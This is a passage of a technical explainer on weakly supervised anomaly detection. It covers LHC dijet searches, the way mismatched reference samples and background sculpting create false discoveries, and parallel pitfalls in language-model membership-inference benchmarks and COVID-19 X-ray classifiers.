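*Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* reports how ATLAS searched the same 139 inverse femtobarns again, using SALAD and CURTAINS. Seven overlapping windows, each 0.6 TeV wide, covered pair masses from 2.6 to 5.0 TeV, with sidebands extending 0.6 TeV on either side of each window. The lowest window had 115,300 events and its sidebands had 659,059, while the highest had 1,559 and its sidebands 6,381. The physicists planned an eighth window at lower masses but dropped it when it failed their validation tests.

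They tried three sets of features: the two jet masses alone, the masses plus a measure of two-prong structure for each jet, and all of these plus a measure of three-prong structure. For each window and feature set, they trained ten classifiers from different random starting points, kept either the top 10% or the top 2% of events, and took the median number kept in each mass bin.

The largest excess was 1.24σ with SALAD and 1.26σ with CURTAINS. In the lowest window, the 10% cut left fewer events than expected, by 2.98σ with SALAD and 2.54σ with CURTAINS. This deficit appeared only when the features were the jet masses alone. The two results are not independent, because they come from the same collisions. The search produced 84 significances, from seven windows, three feature sets, two cuts and two templates. If these were independent, chance alone would produce a deficit of 2.98σ or more in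 about one search in nine. They overlap heavily, so the true probability is lower. A new particle would normally add events, so the deficit does not suggest one, but it did make the upper limits in that window stricter.

The physicists also added simulated signals large enough to produce a 3σ excess before any selection on the jets. For many of these signals, the search found an excess of more than 3σ. SALAD enhanced the signals more at low masses, and CURTAINS enhanced them more at high masses. Using the masses together with the two-prong measure worked for the widest range of signals. Adding the three-prong measure did not help much, even for particles that decay into three quarks.

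The new limits were almost ten times stricter than those from 2020 for the two signals whose decay products differed most in mass, but two to three times weaker for some others. The searches used different statistical methods, so these comparisons don't show how much the templates helped. Within the new search, adding the two-prong measure to the jet masses generally gave better results than using the masses alone.

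### Five methods at CMS

The CMS Collaboration (2024), in *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, compared several approaches in a single search. It covered masses from 1.8 to 6 TeV in 138 inverse femtobarns of data. The methods that compare samples used up to twelve windows, in two staggered sets so that a peak on the boundary of one window would lie well inside another. CMS used five methods:

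- An autoencoder looked for jets that were unlike ordinary ones.
- CWoLa Hunting compared each window with plain sidebands, after adjusting the weights of the jets so that their momenta had the same distribution in both samples.
- Tag N' Train also used the sidebands, but added an autoencoder to make the signal-rich sample purer.
- CATHODE ran in two versions, one of which also used a measure of whether each jet contained bottom quarks.
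- QUAK used simulated examples of many possible signals as a rough guide to what a new particle might look like.

Tag N' Train relies on an assumption like that of the four-region count. If an autoencoder's anomaly score for one jet in a window event is in the top 20%, the other jet goes into the signal-rich sample. In background events, the two jets' scores should be independent, so this selection shouldn't change the other jet's features. In signal events, both jets are often unusual. If 60% of signal jets score that high, the signal fraction roughly triples.

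None of the methods found a significant excess. The largest excess was 2.9σ at 2.3 TeV, from the version of CATHODE with the bottom-quark measure. The other version gave 2.2σ at the same mass, but CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train found nothing above 1.5σ anywhere.

CMS then estimated how sensitive the search would have been to various simulated signals. The biggest improvement over an inclusive search was for a particle that produces two jets with six prongs each. The best method could have discovered it at 5σ with a cross section 6.4 times smaller than the inclusive search would need. The following table shows how many times stricter the expected upper limit was than that of the inclusive search. A value below 1 means that the inclusive search had the stricter limit.

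| Simulated signal | 3 TeV particle | 5 TeV particle |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary jet and one two-prong jet (80 GeV) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two two-prong jets (25 GeV each) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two two-prong jets (80 GeV each) | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Two two-prong jets (400 GeV each) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Two six-prong jets (400 GeV each) | 7.1 | 2.7 |

The methods did badly when at least one jet looked ordinary, as happens when a very light particle's decay products fly so close together that the two prongs merge. Each figure is for the method that did best on that signal. Nobody could know in advance which method would be best for an unknown particle, so any single method would gain less on average.

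An earlier dedicated CMS search for one of the signals set much stricter limits than any of the five methods. QUAK's sensitivity to a signal fell by about 30% when the physicists removed that signal from its simulated examples.

The methods often picked out different events. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* compares them on a simulated signal in which both jets have two prongs, with cuts that let through 1% of the background. CATHODE kept half of the signal events. Tag N' Train also found 46% of the events CATHODE kept, but CWoLa Hunting found only 4% of them. This was partly because CATHODE used both jets together, while the other two scored each jet separately.

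CMS also trained classifiers with true labels on the same features. These classifiers improved the significance two to eight times as much as the search methods improved the limits. Up to about 30% of the difference came from uncertainties that only the limits included. Most of the rest arose because the search methods had to learn the signal from the data.

### Top quarks and streams of stars

None of these searches found a new particle, so CMS also tried the approach on a known one, the top quark. Top quarks usually appear in pairs, and a fast-moving top quark can produce a single jet with a mass of about 175 GeV. The two top quarks do not come from a narrow resonance, so the mass of the pair has no peak. CMS instead randomly chose one jet in each event, placed a window on its mass, and trained the classifier on the features of the other jet. This works if the two jets are independent in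 background events.

With a window from 105 to 220 GeV, about 1% of the events contained top quarks. The physicists kept the 0.1% of events in which the other jet had the highest score. In these events, the mass distribution of the first jet showed clear contributions from top quarks and from the W bosons they decay into. A simple estimate put the significance at more than 10σ. With a window from 65 to 150 GeV, which does not contain the top quark's mass, the physicists did not find the top quarks.

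The physicists estimated the remaining background from ordinary jets by multiplying the number of rejected events at each mass by a constant. This is a version of the four-region count in which a fit to all the masses determines the constant. They had checked in simulation that background events that passed the cut and those that failed it had sufficiently similar mass distributions.

There is no general procedure for constructing the two samples, as Amram and colleagues point out, so each application depends on knowledge of the subject. Most of the searches above assume that the signal forms a narrow peak in mass. Astronomers can make a similar assumption about stellar streams, which are long trails of stars that the Milky Way's gravity has pulled from a small galaxy or star cluster. The stars in a stream still move together, so over a small area of sky their proper motions (apparent movements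 across the sky) are similar. The European satellite Gaia has measured the proper motions of more than a billion stars.

In a search for streams, one component of the proper motion can replace the mass of the jet pair. Stars within a narrow range of values form the window, and those with slightly higher or lower values form the sidebands. The classifier can then use the other component, along with each star's position, colour and brightness. Amram and colleagues report that astronomers have used such methods to detect streams automatically.

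## When the reference sample differs from the target population

Collins and colleagues assumed in their sideband search that the background is identical in the window and the sidebands, so that only signal can make the two samples differ. Real backgrounds always differ a little. When signal is rare, a difference of a few percent is enough for a classifier to rank background above signal, and a search can then report a discovery when the data contain no signal.

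### How a mismatch enters the score

Let $b_1(x)$ be the distribution of background features in the target data, $b_2(x)$ the distribution of background features in the reference sample, and $s(x)$ the distribution of signal features. If the reference sample contains no signal and a fraction $f$ of the target data is signal, a classifier trained to separate the two samples estimates

$$L_{\text{sample}}(x) = \frac{f\,s(x) + (1-f)\,b_1(x)}{b_2(x)} = \frac{b_1(x)}{b_2(x)}\left[(1-f) + f\,\frac{s(x)}{b_1(x)}\right].$$

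The bracket increases with the true likelihood ratio, $s/b_1$, so on its own it would order events correctly. But it is multiplied by the reference mismatch, $b_1/b_2$, which does not depend on the signal. The score is guaranteed to order events by $s/b_1$ only if this factor is constant.

Suppose 0.1% of the target data is signal. Events whose features are 20 times more likely under signal than under background have a score of $0.999 + 0.001 \times 20 = 1.019$. Events whose features never occur in signal but are 5% more common in the target background than in the reference sample have a score of $1.05 \times 0.999 = 1.049$, so the classifier ranks them higher.

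A mismatch of about $f\,(s/b_1 - 1)$ is enough to cancel the advantage of signal-like events. The break-even point therefore falls in proportion to the signal fraction:

| Signal fraction | Score of events 20 times likelier under signal | Break-even mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 190% |
| 1% | 1.19 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 1.019 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0019 | 0.19% |

CWoLa tolerated natural differences between samples of quark and gluon jets because the samples' quark fractions were far apart, but such differences can easily undermine it in a search for a new particle.

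The mismatch also dominates the training. When two samples are nearly alike, separating them lowers the cross-entropy by an amount roughly proportional to the average of $(L_{\text{sample}} - 1)^2$. If 80% of signal and 4% of background events have the signal-like features above, the average is about 0.000015 with 0.1% signal. If half of the background features are 5% more common in the target data and the other half 5% less common, the average is 0.0025, more than 150 times as large. Amram and colleagues warn that a network will typically learn the difference between the backgrounds instead of that between signal and background.

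### From a mismatch to a false discovery

Suppose the reference sample predicts that 10,000 background events in the signal region will pass a cut, but the selected features are 5% more common in the target background. About 10,500 events will pass even if there is no signal. The expected random fluctuation is $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ events, so the excess of 500 events has a significance of 5σ, which is enough to claim a discovery.

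Collecting more data makes this worse. With a relative mismatch $\delta$ and $N$ expected events, the false excess is $\delta N$ and the random fluctuation is $\sqrt{N}$, so the significance is

$$\frac{\delta N}{\sqrt{N}} = \delta\sqrt{N}.$$

A 5% mismatch can produce a false excess of 0.5σ with 100 events, 5σ with 10,000 and 50σ with a million. The significance of a real signal also grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so an excess that becomes more significant as data accumulate may still be false.

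In *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection*, Das, Finke and colleagues (2024) measured the mismatch in a widely used set of simulated jet pairs from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge for anomaly searches. Using only background events, they compared nine overlapping mass windows with their sidebands and set a cut that 1% of the sideband events passed. On average, 14% more window events passed than the sidebands predicted. The statistical uncertainty was 4%, so ignoring the mismatch would have produced a false excess of about 3.5σ.

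Those classifiers used four features that depend only weakly on the mass of the pair. Adding the angular separation of the two jets, which depends strongly on that mass, raised the excess to 101%, so about twice as many events passed as expected. Stricter cuts did not remove the excess. With the four original features and a cut that only 0.01% of sideband events passed, the excess was still 20%, though the statistical uncertainty of 35% would have hidden it.

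### Background sculpting

Most sideband searches estimate the expected number of events in the window from a smooth curve fitted outside it, not directly from the reference sample. This works if the share of background passing the cut is constant or changes slowly with mass. Otherwise, the selection can create a false peak in a smooth background, an effect physicists call background sculpting.

Classifiers trained on windows and sidebands are especially prone to this problem. Mass defines the two samples, so any feature that reveals the mass helps separate them. *Enhancing searches for resonances with machine learning and moment decomposition* (2020) points out that if a classifier can infer the mass, selecting signal-like events just picks out background near the target mass.

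Suppose the only feature is the angle between the jets, which tends to increase with mass:

| | Below the window | In the window | Above the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| All background events | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Small angle | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Medium angle | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Large angle | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Events with a medium angle | 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,500 |

Before any selection, the number of events halves from each range to the next, and there is no peak. If the two sidebands have equal total weight, 30% of the reference events have a medium angle, compared with 40% in the window. The classifier therefore gives medium angles the highest score. After a cut that keeps only those events, a smooth curve through the sideband counts of 6,000 and 1,500 predicts 3,000 events in the window. The window actually contains 4,000, which produces a false excess of 18σ.

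Features that look harmless on their own can together reveal the mass of a jet pair. In *Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning*, Collins, Howe and Nachman (2019) give the example of a single jet's mass and a measure of its width. A jet's mass is roughly its momentum multiplied by its width, so a network given both features can estimate the momentum, and jets with higher momentum usually come from heavier pairs.

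Sculpting can occur even with a perfect reference sample. In *Resonant anomaly detection without background sculpting*, Hallin, Kasieczka and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with artificial background events spread evenly over masses $m$ from −10 to 10. Each event had two features, drawn from normal distributions with mean $c\,m$ and standard deviation 1. They trained classifiers to separate two samples from a narrow window around $m = 0$. Both samples followed the same distribution, so the classifiers could learn only random differences. They then applied the classifiers at all masses with a cut that kept 1% of the window events.

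With $c = 0.001$ the selected events were still evenly spread, but with $c = 0.1$ the mass distribution became severely distorted. At the larger value, the features at $m = 10$ are centred on 1 instead of 0, so many events there have feature values that were rare in the training data, and a classifier's output for such values can be almost anything. The mismatch here is between the training events and the sideband events used for the fit.

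Outlier detection can distort the mass distribution in another way. High-mass events are rare, so an autoencoder tends to mark them as unusual, and a fixed cut keeps too many of them.

### Signal in the reference sample

If some signal leaks into the reference sample but the backgrounds match, the difference between the samples does not create a false excess. The mixed-sample theorem still holds, and the ideal ranking is unchanged as long as the target data have the larger signal fraction.

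The leak does make the signal harder to detect. With 0.1% signal in the target data and 0.05% in the reference sample, the difference in signal fraction is half as large as with a pure reference sample, so the classifier needs about four times as much data. The score of events that are 20 times more likely under signal falls from 1.019 to $1.019/1.0095 \approx 1.009$. A background mismatch of 0.9%, rather than 1.9%, is then enough to cancel their higher score. If the reference sample has the larger signal fraction, for example because a badly placed window leaves most of the peak in a sideband, the classifier scores signal-like events below background-like ones and the cut removes signal.

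### Signal that looks different elsewhere

The signal itself can also have different features in the target population. In the earlier hospital example, the blood marker is high in 80% of infected patients and 20% of healthy people. Suppose a walk-in clinic uses the same test on 10,000 visitors, of whom 1,000 are infected. Their infections are milder, and the marker is high in only 40% of them. It is still high in 20% of healthy people, so there is no false excess, but the test now detects 400 of the infected visitors instead of 800.

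Estimates that rely on the old efficiency will also be wrong. In the clinic, $400 + 1{,}800 = 2{,}200$ visitors have a high reading. Someone who assumes the hospital's 80% and 20% would solve $0.8n + 0.2(10{,}000 - n) = 2{,}200$ and conclude that only about 333 visitors are infected.

A sideband search is less prone to this problem because the classifier learns from the same kind of signal it later selects. The problem matters more when someone transfers a trained classifier to new conditions or trains one on simulated signal.

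### Leaving out features that reveal the mass

The simplest way to reduce a background mismatch is to leave out the features that cause it. In their 2019 study, Collins and colleagues described each jet by its mass, its number of charged particles and several ratios that do not reveal the momentum even when combined with the jet mass. The heaviest jets still depended noticeably on the mass of the jet pair, so they discarded events with a jet mass above 500 GeV for the heavier jet or 300 GeV for the lighter one. Their simulated background then produced no significant peak, but they acknowledged that real data might contain correlations that the simulation lacks.

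However, the discarded features may be the ones that would have identified the signal, and *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection* showed that searches gain a lot from extra features. In the same study, Das and colleagues report that mild correlations with mass typically have little effect on how well sideband training works.

This does not contradict the 14% excess in the 2024 study, which used the same simulated background and four features that depend only weakly on mass, because the two studies measured different things. A classifier can rank signal well enough to be useful and still let through 14% more background than expected. So a feature set that is good enough for training may not be good enough for counting events.

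### Reweighting

Instead of dropping a feature, one can weight events so that the feature has the same distribution in both samples. Suppose 70% of sideband jets have low momentum and 30% high momentum, while the window has 60% and 40%. Weighting the window's low-momentum jets by $70/60 = 1.17$ and its high-momentum jets by $30/40 = 0.75$ gives it the same proportions as the sideband.

The same weights correct any other feature that depends on mass only through momentum. Suppose 20% of low-momentum jets and 40% of high-momentum jets are wide, so that the share of wide jets is 26% in the sidebands and 28% in the window. Weighting brings the window's share down to 26%. But if 42% of the window's high-momentum jets are wide, the weighted share is 26.6%. The remaining difference is between jets of the same momentum, so these weights cannot remove it.

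The CMS Collaboration used three adjustments of this kind when training its CWoLa Hunting classifiers:

1. Increase the weight of the upper sideband until it equals that of the much larger lower sideband.
2. Give the window the same total weight as the two sidebands together.
3. Divide the jets into 20 ranges of momentum and weight the window jets so that their momentum distribution matches that of the sidebands.

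Ranges with few jets could produce extreme weights, so CMS limited the weights in the last step to between 0.1 and 5. In simulated background, the classifiers strongly distorted the mass distribution without these adjustments, but it stayed smooth with them. CMS also trained separate classifiers for the heavier and the lighter jet in each event. This allowed further measures against this distortion but prevented the classifiers from using relations between the two jets.

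CMS let its autoencoder's threshold vary with mass so that the same share of events passed at every mass. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, notes that this preserves the shape of the background by construction. A threshold that followed the data too closely would also flatten a real peak. To avoid this, CMS calculated the threshold for each quarter of the data from the other three quarters and smoothed it with a cubic curve. According to Amram and colleagues, this is much harder with classifiers trained on the signal region, because their behaviour varies with the data.

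### Penalising dependence on mass

Another approach adds a training penalty when the score depends on mass. *Simulation-Assisted Decorrelation for Resonant Anomaly Detection* (Benkendorfer, Le Pottier and Nachman, 2020) explains why this can fail with real data. A signal that appears only in the window makes the other features depend on mass, so a classifier trained to ignore all such dependence may also ignore the signal.

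They avoid this by applying the penalty to simulated events, which contain only background. The classifier $h$ minimises

$$-\sum_{\substack{\text{window}\\ \text{data}}}\log h - \sum_{\substack{\text{sideband}\\ \text{data}}}\log(1-h) + \lambda\Biggl[\,\sum_{\substack{\text{window}\\ \text{simulation}}}\log h + \sum_{\substack{\text{sideband}\\ \text{simulation}}}\log(1-h)\Biggr].$$

The first two terms are the usual cross-entropy. The bracket has the opposite sign, so separating the simulated window from the simulated sidebands increases the loss. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

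The test used background events from Pythia as data and events from Herwig as the simulation. Adding a tenth of the pair mass to each jet mass made the jet masses depend strongly on the pair mass. The test also included 1,500 signal events, enough for an excess of about 2σ before any cut. An ordinary sideband classifier could not find the signal. At strict cuts it preferentially removed signal, because the signal's features resembled those of the sidebands more than those of the window. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new method performed almost as well as a classifier with a perfect reference sample.

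The method assumes that the simulation correctly models how background features change with mass. *Null Hypothesis Test for Anomaly Detection* (2022), which also uses simulation only to remove correlations, argues that the simulation can be considerably less precise for this purpose than for predicting all the features of real data. It also notes that as the signal fraction falls, correlations become more dominant and can strongly bias the score.

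### Interpolated templates

CATHODE, SALAD and CURTAINS reduce the mismatch by using the sidebands to build a background template for the window. SALAD also uses simulation. *Classifying Anomalies THrough Outer Density Estimation (CATHODE)* (2021) presents its template as robust to features correlated with mass, because the method estimates the features separately at each mass before interpolating.

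Even a good template differs from real background. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025), a classifier trained to separate real background from a CATHODE template reached an AUC of 0.55, whereas a perfect template would give 0.5. By comparison, even a perfect signal classifier would have an AUC of only 0.505 when separating pure background from data with 1% signal, according to the formula for noisy labels. The search still found its simulated signals, perhaps because the template was worst at low values of each feature, where there was little signal.

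A better template does not prevent sculpting either, as the test with two identical samples showed. Hallin and colleagues found little distortion when CATHODE used the four standard features of the LHC Olympics data, but severe distortion after they added the angular separation of the jets.

### Describing each event relative to its mass

LaCATHODE changes the features instead of the template. CATHODE's normalizing flow already contains a mass-dependent transformation that turns background features into a standard normal distribution. LaCATHODE applies this transformation to the real events and trains the classifier on the resulting latent features $z$. Since the background has the same distribution of $z$ at every mass, a cut on $z$ keeps the same fraction of background at every mass.

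In the example with features centred on $c\,m$, the transformation is simply

$$z = x - c\,m.$$

With $c = 0.1$, a feature value of 1.2 gives $z = 1.2$ at $m = 0$, where the value is unusual, and $z = 0.2$ at $m = 10$, where it is ordinary. A classifier that used $z$ left the mass distribution flat.

For jets, the exact transformation is unknown, so the flow has to learn it from the sidebands and interpolate it into the window. If the interpolation is wrong, the transformed background is no longer normally distributed, and both the ranking and the protection against sculpting get worse. On the LHC Olympics data, LaCATHODE almost eliminated sculpting, even with the angular separation included, but with that feature it was less sensitive to signal than CATHODE.

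### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is a general technique for making a network insensitive to differences between two sets of data. Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, used it to remove information about mass. Their network has a shared first part and two branches:

1. One branch learns to separate the events in the window from the background template.
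2. The other branch receives only sideband events and learns either to tell whether they come from below or above the window, or to predict their mass.
3. Training adjusts both branches to do their tasks better. When the adjustments from the mass branch reach the shared part, the program reverses their sign, so the shared part changes in a way that makes the mass branch do worse.

After enough training, the shared part should pass on little information about mass but still pass on enough other information to find a signal. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the mass branch influences training.

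They tested this on the LHC Olympics data with three kinds of reference sample and trained each version ten times. To measure sculpting, they compared the mass distributions before and after a cut, using a quantity that is close to 1 if the differences are random.

With a perfect template, adding the angular separation to the four standard features increased this measure more than tenfold. Several runs had clear peaks or dips in the window. Training the second branch to distinguish the two sidebands brought the measure back to nearly 1, with essentially no loss of sensitivity. Predicting the mass also greatly reduced the sculpting but made small signals somewhat harder to find.

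The results with CATHODE were similar, although some distortion remained. LaCATHODE gave smoother mass distributions but was less sensitive to signal. Part of that difference was technical, because the researchers could average several flows for CATHODE but not for LaCATHODE.

Plain sidebands were the hardest case. With the four standard features, domain adaptation removed most of the false peak, and sensitivity stayed the same or improved slightly. When the angular separation was added, the version that distinguishes the two sidebands did not remove the peak at any weight from 0.02 to 5, while the version that predicts the mass removed it in five of the ten runs. Both versions recovered some sensitivity, while the original method had essentially none.

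Benne and colleagues do not establish why predicting the mass worked better here. The table of angles suggests one reason distinguishing the sidebands might fail. A network that kept only the information on whether an angle is medium could not tell the sidebands apart, because the share of medium angles is 30% in both. But that share is 40% in the window, so selecting medium angles would create a peak.

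The study tested only one kind of signal and did not fit the mass distributions completely. The researchers chose $\lambda$ partly by checking how well the network found that signal, which would not be possible in a search for something unknown. When $\lambda$ was too large, some runs could not find the signal. The researchers suggest using simulated background to find the smallest $\lambda$ that suppresses sculpting enough. The technique does not work directly with decision trees, which are common in searches with many features.

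### Why the sidebands cannot settle the matter

These remedies reduce the mismatch, but the sidebands alone are not enough to confirm that it is gone. They contain no events with masses inside the window, and the window may contain signal. Any difference between the window and a prediction from the sidebands could therefore come from signal or from a change in the background.

In the example with the angles, the sidebands predict that 35% of background events in the window have a small angle, 30% a medium one and 35% a large one. The actual shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The background may simply have changed. But if one event in seven were signal, always with a medium angle, and the background were exactly as predicted, the shares would be the same:

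$$\tfrac67 \times 35\% = 30\%, \qquad \tfrac67 \times 30\% + \tfrac17 = 40\%, \qquad \tfrac67 \times 35\% = 30\%.$$

With a signal this large, the total number of events would help to decide, because about 1,700 signal events on top of the expected 10,000 background events would be obvious. But a random fluctuation of 100 events would hide 10 signal events, and a small change in the background could produce the same total.

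Das and colleagues measured how misleading a sideband check can be. They used a CATHODE-style model to generate artificial events at sideband masses and compared these with the real sideband events. The table shows how many more background events passed the cut than the artificial sample predicted, both in the sidebands and in the window. The last column gives an estimate for the window from Herwig, another simulation.

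| Share of artificial events passing | Sideband check | True excess in the window | Estimate from Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 77% | 71% | 25% |

At the loosest cut, the model described the sidebands almost perfectly. Most of the error came from interpolating into the window, which the sideband check could not test. At the strictest cut, most of the error came from describing rare events, and the sideband check detected it. Much of this error did not appear in the Herwig simulation because Herwig's rare events were easier to model than those in the data.

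The researchers combined the two estimates by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They raised the expected background by this amount and included an equally large systematic uncertainty. They then compared the number of events in the window with this expectation, without fitting the mass distribution, so sculpting could not affect the result. They did the same for plain sidebands, using only the Herwig estimate. Neither search produced a false discovery when there was no signal. With 1,000 signal events, which gave $S/\sqrt{B} \approx 2.2$ before any cut, both searches exceeded 5σ at some of the cuts when they used the four standard features.

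The larger uncertainty makes it harder to detect a signal. With plain sidebands and the loosest cut, the systematic uncertainty was 14% and the statistical uncertainty only 4%, so more data would have helped little. When the angular separation was added, the estimated mismatch rose to about 100%. The search with plain sidebands still gave no false alarm, but it no longer found the signal.

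## Mismatched reference samples outside physics

In a sideband search, the same detector records the target data and the reference sample, and the two usually differ only slightly. In other fields, the reference sample may come from a different year, a different hospital or a computer program. The mismatch can be so large that a classifier scores almost perfectly without learning anything about the classes it is supposed to separate.

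### Texts in a language model's training data

Companies seldom disclose the texts they use to train language models. An author may want to know whether a company used a particular book, and a researcher may want to know whether the training data included the questions in a test. Membership inference is the attempt to find out from the model's behaviour. Researchers call texts in the training data members and all other texts non-members. They call a method for telling the two apart an attack. Most attacks rely on the tendency of models to predict a text better after training on it.

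To measure how well an attack works, researchers need both members and non-members. Members are fairly easy to guess, since most models train on Wikipedia and other well-known sources. Non-members are harder to find, because almost any older web page could have been in the training data. Many benchmarks therefore took their non-members from texts written after training ended. WikiMIA, for example, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events in 2023 or later as non-members.

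If members are the signal, the newer texts are the reference sample, and they differ from the members in date as well as membership. A model that finished training in 2022 will predict a page about a 2023 election poorly. It will do better on a page about a 2012 election, even one it never saw, because it trained on other pages about that election. An attack can therefore score well just by separating old texts from new ones.

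Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, measured how well the texts alone reveal membership, using "blind" classifiers that never query a language model. Their first classifier for WikiMIA labelled a text a member if it mentioned no date after 2022. It found 52% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A classifier based on word counts found 95% at the same false positive rate, on texts it had not trained on. The best published attack, which did query the model, found 43%.

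Blind classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight benchmarks in the study, though sometimes only narrowly. The following table shows four of them:

| Benchmark | What gave members away | Non-members wrongly flagged | Members found by best attack | Members found by blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Words linked to dates | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Format of the preface | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
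| LAION-MI (images with captions) | Traces of translation | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, February and March 2023 | Topical words | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The last three were meant to avoid such differences. All the Gutenberg books dated from 1850 to 1910, but the non-members were added to the online library later, after it changed the format of the text it adds to each book. Even without that text, a blind classifier found 16.6% of the members. LAION-MI used samples that were hard to tell apart on average, but the non-members' captions were machine translations into English, and a few members contained characters that the translation program could not produce. The research papers were only a month apart, yet those from March were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month, or to carry a label from a conference with a March deadline.

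These results do not prove that the attacks detect no membership at all, only that the benchmarks could not show whether they do.

Newer benchmarks have the same flaw. WikiMIA-24 takes its non-members from after 2024, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) notes that moving the date probably doesn't fix the original problem. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) confirmed this in *FiMMIA* with a blind classifier that reached an AUC of 0.999, versus 0.998 for the best attack.

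They considered LAION-MI mostly unaffected, because a blind classifier for the images found only 1.1% of the members while flagging 1% of the non-members, which is close to chance. But in the earlier study the captions had revealed which samples were members, and a blind classifier can detect a mismatch only in the features it uses.

### Random splits and matched samples

The most reliable remedy is to split a collection of texts at random and train the model on only one part. Das, Zhang and Tramèr recommend testing attacks on models whose developers did this. If the developers also filtered the training part, for instance by quality, researchers must apply the same filter to the non-members.

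Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models on random halves of collections of web text. The models had up to a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each text, the attack compared one model's prediction error with the errors of up to 256 others, some trained on that text and some not. When models trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7. The AUC depended on how often a model trained on the same text. For one model, it was 0.620 after a single pass through its training data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data.

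Nobody can go back and split the training data of an existing model, but if the data are public, researchers can look for matching non-members. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, did this for OLMo 2, a family of models with fully open training data:

1. They took candidate non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that overlapped with it too much.
2. Where the developers had kept only texts above a quality limit, they chose members just above the limit and non-members just below it.
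3. They selected members so that the lengths, the word frequencies and, where known, the dates matched those of the non-members.

A blind word-count classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, as expected. The best attack averaged 0.68, and the average over all 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples was 0.58. Some texts were much easier to detect. The better attacks averaged 0.88 and 0.90 on two versions of a collection of school mathematics problems.

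Shi and colleagues also made a deliberately mismatched version by choosing the members at random. This changed the AUC of some attacks by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of one attack rose by 0.29 and that of another fell by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide real evidence of membership as well as create false evidence.

If the samples cannot be matched, a blind comparison can at least measure the effect of the mismatch. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. The researchers run the same test on a second model that was certainly not trained on it. Any success with the second model must come from differences between the samples, so only the additional success with the first is evidence of training.

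### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

This kind of mismatch can occur even when every example has a true label. In 2020, many research groups trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, each labelled with a diagnosis. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups often took them from one source and the negative images from another.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar dataset. Its 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources, while its 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. A network was supposed to learn signs of disease in the lungs, but it could classify these images just as well using any feature that distinguished the two sources.

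Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, showed how easily a network can recognise an image's source. They covered most of the lungs with a black square and trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from. The network separated the COVID-19 collection from the other three with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99.

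They then trained networks, still using images with the lungs removed, to separate the COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, and tested them on the third. The AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68. The networks had apparently learned to recognise the collections of negative images, and they labelled almost anything unfamiliar as COVID-19.

When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from Spain, half of the predictive performance disappeared. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks often highlighted the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of these markers differed between the sources. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the markers multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had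 much smaller effects.

Taking both classes from one region did not solve the problem. The Spanish positives and negatives still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods, and networks trained on them also did badly on outside data. Domain adaptation could not help either, because if all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, removing information about the source also removes the information about the disease.

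Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to look for subtler differences before training a diagnostic classifier. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups, altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, and trained networks to separate the groups. These networks were not trained to detect disease, so if one can separate the positives from the negatives in a COVID-19 dataset, the two classes probably differ in sharpness or contrast.

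On COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, these networks had AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets that medical professionals had compiled, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then trained one diagnostic network on COVIDx and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where both classes came from the same hospitals and the same months. The table shows their AUCs on new images from the same source and on the three other datasets:

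| Training data | Same source | Wisconsin | Spain | Several US institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The network that scored lower on its own source performed better everywhere else. According to DeGrave, in an article from the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, where the earlier study took place, the faulty networks were probably rarely or never used clinically. Most doctors relied on laboratory tests instead.

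### Decoys in protein identification

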